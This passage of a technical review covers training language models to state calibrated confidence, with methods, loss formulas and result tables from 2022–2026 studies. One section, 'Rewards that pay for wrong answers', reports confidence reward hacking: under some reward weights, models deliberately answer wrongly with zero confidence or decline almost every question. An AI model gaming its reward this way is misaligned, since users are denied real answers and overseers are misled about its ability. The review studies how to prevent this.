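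| Both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

Pairwise training alone did not improve discrimination, while training on both tasks gave the highest AUROC on both sets. The untrained model had the lowest ECE on TruthfulQA, so training the model to better separate right from wrong answers did not always improve its calibration on unfamiliar questions.

The finding suggests that models can learn to respond to a type of request without learning a general estimate of their own accuracy. Switching between the two tasks is a much larger change than rewording a prompt, and transfer between formats is easier when the task stays the same. For example, Li and colleagues found that ConfTuner's training on written numbers partly carried over to "high", "medium" and "low". Steyvers and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues, trained models on only one task and often used a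 single answer format. That work therefore can't show whether a model's reports would be consistent across tasks.

An agreement penalty could directly train the model's preferences between questions to match its stated confidence. A consistency function in the form that Pres and colleagues propose could return −1 when the model prefers one question in a pair but states a lower confidence for it, and 0 otherwise. Training on both tasks does not directly train this match, because each example has its own label and no loss compares the two replies.

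### What ordinary fine-tuning does to confidence

Every method above also involves ordinary fine-tuning, which can change confidence even when no training objective targets it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this effect for translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and grade-school mathematics, using six models with up to 14 billion parameters. It trained the models to answer, then tested twelve confidence measures computed from token probabilities or repeated outputs, but not verbalized confidence.

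The researchers ranked outputs by confidence, removed the least confident ones first, and tracked the quality of the rest. Their score is 1 if this works as well as ranking by true quality and 0 if it works no better than removing outputs at random. They call this calibration, but it measures discrimination, because overstating confidence by 30 points on every answer would not change the score.

Fine-tuning worsened the score in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and measure, and improved it in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant.

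This almost even split may be partly an artefact. Some of the measures, such as token entropy, rise when a model is less certain, and their score changes are nearly the opposite of those for token probability. For the BART model on SQuAD, the score rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for entropy. If the study treated higher entropy as higher confidence, it would have counted the same improvement once as a gain and once as a loss. Higher average token probability clearly means higher confidence, and on that measure alone the score improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were on mathematics.

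Changes in individual outputs are more worrying. Between the first pass through the training data and the end of training, the Llama model's average log probability rose on 51% of SQuAD test questions while the quality of its answer fell. On 12%, log probability fell while quality rose, and on the remaining 37% the two moved in the same direction. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

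The researchers point to familiarity as one cause. On some datasets, outputs more similar to the training data had slightly higher confidence, whether or not they were better. Training on many templates could likewise make each one more familiar and raise the model's probabilities under all of them. Confidence would then agree better across templates partly because it was higher everywhere, which would look like success on an agreement score.

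A fair test of an agreement penalty therefore needs a second model trained on the same questions and templates without the penalty. When training stops also matters. In the 2026 study, the ranking score fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass through the data to the next, and the confidence measure that was best after a few passes was not always best at the end. Choosing the version of a model with the most accurate answers, as Sadrieh did, can yield one whose confidence is less informative than it was a pass earlier.

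## How trained confidence becomes uninformative, and what prevents it

A model that writes 90% after every answer has perfect confidence agreement, but its confidence is uninformative. An agreement penalty can't distinguish this state, called collapse, from informative confidence, because the penalty depends only on differences in confidence between wordings. An anchor loss can distinguish them, but studies from 2026 found that training with correctness labels can still leave confidence nearly constant or make the answers worse.

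### What the penalty does with and without an anchor

Suppose a model gives the same answer under $J$ wordings of a question, with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_J$. A penalty on the variance of these confidences is zero whenever they are equal, whether at 0.2 or at 0.95. It is therefore zero when the model gives each question its own well-chosen confidence, but also when it gives every question the same confidence. Most models start close to the second case because they report high confidence for almost everything, and the penalty alone does not push them away from it.

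Now add the Brier score as an anchor. Let $p_j$ be the accuracy that the anchor pulls toward under wording $j$, meaning the share of right answers among questions that look alike to the model under that wording. Leaving out terms that don't depend on confidence, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(c_j - p_j)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(c_j - \bar c)^2.$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each $c_j$ is zero, so $(c_j - p_j) + \lambda(c_j - \bar c) = 0$. Averaging this over the wordings cancels the second term and gives $\bar c = m$, the mean of the $p_j$. Substituting $m$ for $\bar c$ gives

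$$c_j = m + \frac{p_j - m}{1+\lambda}.$$

The table applies the formula to two invented questions.

| λ | Question 1, wording A | Question 1, wording B | Question 2, wording A | Question 2, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The penalty shrinks the difference in confidence between wordings of the same question, but however large λ becomes, the average confidence stays at 0.70 for the first question and 0.20 for the second.

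The formula assumes that training can set the confidence for each question separately. Templates A and B in the earlier example broke this assumption because they reflected different evidence, so a large λ pushed every confidence toward 0.7. The penalty therefore preserves differences between questions that the model can detect under every wording and removes those it can detect under only one. Paraphrases usually share most of their evidence, so if a model's confidence still collapses when it is trained with a sound anchor, the cause is more likely to be its training targets or the way it learns from them.

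### Two safeguards from 2022 that use no labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trains a probe on a model's internal activations. It trains neither the model's answers nor its stated confidence. The probe gives a probability of being true to a statement ($p^+$) and to its negation ($p^-$), and its loss has two parts:

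$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it could be minimized by assigning 0.5 to everything. The second part adds 0.25 in that case, but only 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is the same if the false statement gets the 0.9, because neither part uses the right answer. The second part prevents the uninformative 0.5 by pushing probabilities to the extremes, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who wants calibration.

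Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, fine-tuned models to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example under different prompts. This trained answers, and it could end with the same answer to every example. To decide when to stop training, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

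Here $P$ is the share of prompt pairs that get the same answer, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each prediction were drawn at random from the model's overall mix of answers. If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time and its answers agree in 93% of pairs, kappa is only 0.26, because chance would produce 90.5% agreement. A model that answers "yes" half the time and agrees in 80% of pairs has a kappa of 0.6, which is higher than the first model's despite its lower raw agreement. The ratio suggested earlier, of variation across prompts to variation across questions, would make a similar correction for confidence, though neither measure can detect a model that is consistently wrong.

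### Training targets that are nearly all high

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B's answers and verbalized confidence together, but a filter that looked sensible ruined the experiment. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence target by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target therefore uses correctness labels, although the paper's title refers to self-consistency. The model was right all ten times on 963 questions and never right on 729, which left only 308 in between.

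To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Of these, 963 (87%) had a target confidence of 95%, so a model could fit the data well by always writing 95%. The results below are for 1,000 new trivia questions.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy | Replies near maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| With the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
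| Without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

Cacioli registered a decision rule before collecting the test data, and the result with the filter met the rule's condition for stopping. The run without the filter was an unplanned follow-up to that failure. As a control, Cacioli trained a model on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled among questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, about chance, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The filter also didn't preserve accuracy, which fell by about 7.5 points with or without it.

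The rescued model's confidence is informative but crude. It wrote 5% for 494 answers and 95% for 498. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. In training, 85% of the questions were at one extreme or the other, so the model was taught little about intermediate values. This puts agreement across paraphrases at risk, because a paraphrase that changes the model's judgement at all would move its confidence by 90 points. Cacioli did not test paraphrases.

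A probe on one of the original model's middle layers had an AUROC of 0.837, so the trained model's stated confidence was still less informative than the original model's activations. The evidence also comes from one model and one training run. On MMLU, which was not part of training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but a change in the format of the replies may explain part of that increase.

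### Confidence values that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning scores the replies a model samples, so it can teach the model little about confidence values it rarely writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's distribution of stated confidence before this training its confidence prior. In ten replies per mathematics question from each of three reasoning models, fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. The wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

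Take a model that writes 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02, for answers that are right 30% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.6325 for writing 95% and 0.21 for writing 30%, and the model's average is 0.624. The expected training signal that raises the logit of "30%" is its probability times its advantage over the average:

$$0.02 \times (0.624 - 0.21) \approx 0.008.$$

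If the model wrote each number half the time, the signal would be 0.106, about thirteen times as strong. Training also depends on chance, since eight independent samples would contain no "30%" in 85% of cases.

ConfTuner's loss avoids the sampling noise, but its gradient for each number token's logit includes that token's probability as a factor, so rare numbers still get a weak signal. ConfTuner's gains show that the model can learn despite this. Supervised fine-tuning on a written target avoids the problem because the gradient for the target's logit is one minus the target's probability, or 0.98 for a number that the model writes 2% of the time.

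Wang and colleagues tracked three reinforcement learning methods that train answers and verbalized confidence together. During training, ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC also fell, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. The models' confidence moved closer to their average accuracy by shifting probability among a few high values, but it became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

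Results were better on held-out questions, where four of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested had a higher AUROC than the original model. This may be because most of the methods trained the model only on questions with a mix of right and wrong replies, where differences in difficulty between questions help less. But confidence still varied too little with difficulty. For one method, RLCR, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, while average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

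### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 replies to each training question and compute the share that are right.
2. Give each reply a target halfway between that share and its own outcome. If the model is right 40% of the time, right replies get 0.7 and wrong replies 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, so the best confidence for the question as a whole does not change.
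3. Balance the targets. Before this step, 61% of them were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues drew 349 replies for each of 100 target values.
4. Train the confidence number on every reply, but train the reasoning and the answer only on right replies.

The last step solves the problem Cacioli's filter was meant to solve while keeping the low-confidence examples. Training entirely on correct replies gave a mathematics AUROC of 0.776, against 0.799 for CalibSFT. The damage was much milder than in the Gemma experiment, probably because the confidence targets for correct replies still varied from about 0.5 to 1.

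The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics questions like those in training and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual. RLCR rewards the model for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. C3RL uses a scale from 0 to 9.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
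| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.622 |
| CalibSFT, then C3RL | 0.144 | 0.797 | 0.174 | 0.630 |

Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five methods on both groups, and raised accuracy by a little over one point on average. It also made the confidence values more varied. After C3RL alone, three confidence values accounted for 96% of replies on mathematics, and C3RL was the only method whose AUROC ended below the original model's. After RLCR alone, three values accounted for 66% of replies on the other questions, and starting from CalibSFT cut that share to 10%.

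CalibSFT by itself gave a lower AUROC on unfamiliar questions than the original model and made the model badly underconfident on easy ones. On grade-school mathematics, where the model was right 95% of the time, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Without balanced targets, the fine-tuned model had a slightly higher AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) but used few distinct confidence values. This comparison was made before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the later gain came from balancing.

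A narrow starting range can be low as well as high. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidence got stuck near 0.1 under three of its reward schemes, probably because the model misread the scale. For example, a model that takes a scale of 0 to 100 to run from 0 to 10 writes 10 when it is certain, and the program reads that as 0.1. Checking a few of the model's written numbers by hand before training would catch this.

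### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

When training changes answers and verbalized confidence together, a model has another way to become calibrated. It can give a wrong answer on purpose and state a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they studied it with a family of rewards that pay

$$1 - k(1-c)^2 \text{ for a right answer and } -kc^2 \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

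A model that is right with probability $p$ and reports confidence $c = p$ receives an average reward of $p - kp(1-p)$, where $k$ is the weight on the Brier penalty. If it gives up and reports zero confidence, it receives 0. RLCR uses $k = 1$, which makes the average reward for trying $p^2$, so trying is better whenever $p > 0$. With $k = 2$, the average is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative for $0 < p < 1/2$. On a question with a 30% chance of success, the model would lose 0.12 on average by trying. With the Brier score alone and no reward for being right, the average is $-p(1-p)$, so giving up is always at least as good.

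Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, which made many questions hard to answer. These are the results for Gemma 4 E2B.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Replies that decline to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.1% | 0.463 | 0.74 | 22% |
| Right answers only | 39.8% | 0.586 | 0.52 | 0.3% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.055 | – | 99.9% |
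| Right answers and Brier score, $k=2$ | 29.8% | 0.108 | 0.90 | 43% |
| Right answers and Brier score, $k=1$ | 41.9% | 0.074 | 0.73 | 2% |

The second row shows a model trained without an anchor. Its confidence averaged 98% and differed little between right and wrong answers. In the third row, the model declined almost every question and gave nearly all its replies a confidence of about 5%. An agreement penalty would be low for both models.

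The loss of accuracy varied with the data. When a small Qwen model was trained with $k=2$, its accuracy hardly changed on one mathematics dataset but fell to zero on a harder one. On the modified HotpotQA, the largest relative drop was on the hard questions, from 21.0% under the right-answers-only reward to 9.6%. In one example from training, six of eight replies to a question amounted to "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and the other two gave an actual answer with confidences of 60% and 70%.

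Keeping $k$ at 1 or below removes the incentive. So does training the confidence on fixed answers, as the training step described earlier does.

An anchor can also be sound in theory but too weak to matter. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards is highest when the model states its true probability, and it gives no credit for abstaining. But stating 90% for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct lowers the expected reward by only about 0.05, compared with 0.36 when $k=1$. Gemma remained overconfident by 39 points after training with this reward. A proper scoring rule puts the optimum at the true probability, but training may stop far from it if the penalty for misstating confidence is small.

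### Training the order of confidences

A ranking loss rewards a model for giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right, without setting target values for that confidence. A model that gives every answer the same confidence doesn't rank them, so it can't score well. *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train only verbalized confidence. One model, which stays unchanged, answers the question, and a second model reads the question and answer and writes a confidence.

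One training method samples several answers to each question and estimates reliability as the share that are right. It then samples several confidences for one answer and scores each by how much it would improve the Spearman correlation (a measure of how well two rankings match) between confidence and reliability over a reference set. Training makes the best-scoring confidence more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely.

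The method needs a supervised fine-tuning stage first, because the score can reinforce the wrong order if the initial confidences are unrelated or negatively related to reliability. Ranking also doesn't determine the confidence values themselves, so an anchor still has to set them. Li, Hu and colleagues prove that any confidence measure that rises with reliability maximizes the objective, so confidences of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 would satisfy it as well as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

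In practice the ranking stage improved both properties in most tests, as these results on MMLU show.

| Model | Training of the confidence model | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.170 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised only | 0.068 | 0.433 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised, then ranking | 0.025 | 0.477 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised only | 0.066 | 0.316 |
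| Mistral-7B | Supervised, then ranking | 0.073 | 0.408 |

Most of the gain came from the supervised stage. Replacing the ranking score with the distance between confidence and reliability gave Llama almost the same rank correlation (0.469) but a much worse expected calibration error (0.137). This is surprising because, under the theory, ranking has no advantage in setting the overall level of confidence.

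In their training data, Li, Hu and colleagues paired a question with a right answer if the answering model got it right at least half the time, and with a wrong answer otherwise. This is a weakness because no question appears with both, so the confidence model can do well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. Such a model could be well calibrated, rank answers well and agree perfectly across paraphrases, yet have no sensitivity, like the constant predictor described earlier.

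### Making confidence depend on the answer

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) identifies this lack of dependence on the answer as a primary cause of overconfidence. Its fine-tuning method trains verbalized confidence to depend on the answer the model gave. This complements an agreement penalty, which trains confidence to stay the same when a prompt is reworded or reformatted.

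Wang and colleagues provide a test of the principle by varying CalibSFT's targets, which mix the success rate on the question with the outcome of the individual reply. When the weight on the success rate is 1, right and wrong replies to a question have the same target, and when it is 0, the target depends only on the reply's outcome. The models in this comparison had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

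| Weight on the question's success rate | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other | Brier score, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.681 | 0.592 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.669 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.678 | 0.177 |
| 0.75 | 0.759 | 0.658 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.572 | 0.199 |

Targets that ignored whether the reply was correct did worse at separating right replies from wrong ones, especially on unfamiliar questions. Targets that ignored the question's difficulty also did badly, because every target was then 0 or 1. When a target combines the reply's correctness with the question's success rate, the success rate can have at most half the weight before a wrong reply can get a higher target than a right one. At a weight of 0.75, for example, a wrong reply to an easy question can get a higher target than a right reply to a hard one.

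An agreement penalty would undo what the model learns from such targets unless it compared only replies with the same answer, as the training step described earlier does.

### Which measures reveal the problem

A model can easily reach a low ECE without informative confidence. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often involve arithmetic, one of the reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.023 because its confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83%, but its AUROC was only 0.593. Starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.759 and ECE to 0.136, so choosing by ECE alone would have favored the less useful model. Li, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with Mistral-7B on DROP. Training with ConfTuner gave the lowest ECE of all methods, 0.021, but a rank correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.578 after the ranking stage.

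AUROC can mislead in the other direction, so it is informative only alongside accuracy. In the reward study, the Gemma model with $k=2$ had the highest AUROC (0.90) but declined 43% of the questions. Wrong answers are easy to identify when a model gives them on purpose and with low confidence. This model also had a better Brier score than the model with $k=1$ (0.124 versus 0.212), although the $k=1$ model answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

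A high AUROC also does not establish sensitivity, as the constant predictor showed. None of these 2026 training studies measured sensitivity or confidence agreement across equivalent prompts, so their safeguards remain untested under an agreement penalty.

Counting the distinct confidence values a model uses gives early warning that its confidence is becoming uninformative, and it takes little compute and no labels. The count measures spread, not accuracy, so it can't replace the other tests.

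Wang and colleagues also measured how a narrow range of confidence affects a program that acts on it. They looked for a confidence threshold that would, with 95% certainty, keep errors to at most 20% of accepted answers. On the non-mathematical questions, none of the five reinforcement learning methods had such a threshold, so the program would have to reject every answer. Applying CalibSFT before reinforcement learning let the program accept 17% to 23% of the answers, compared with 54.5% under a perfect ranking.
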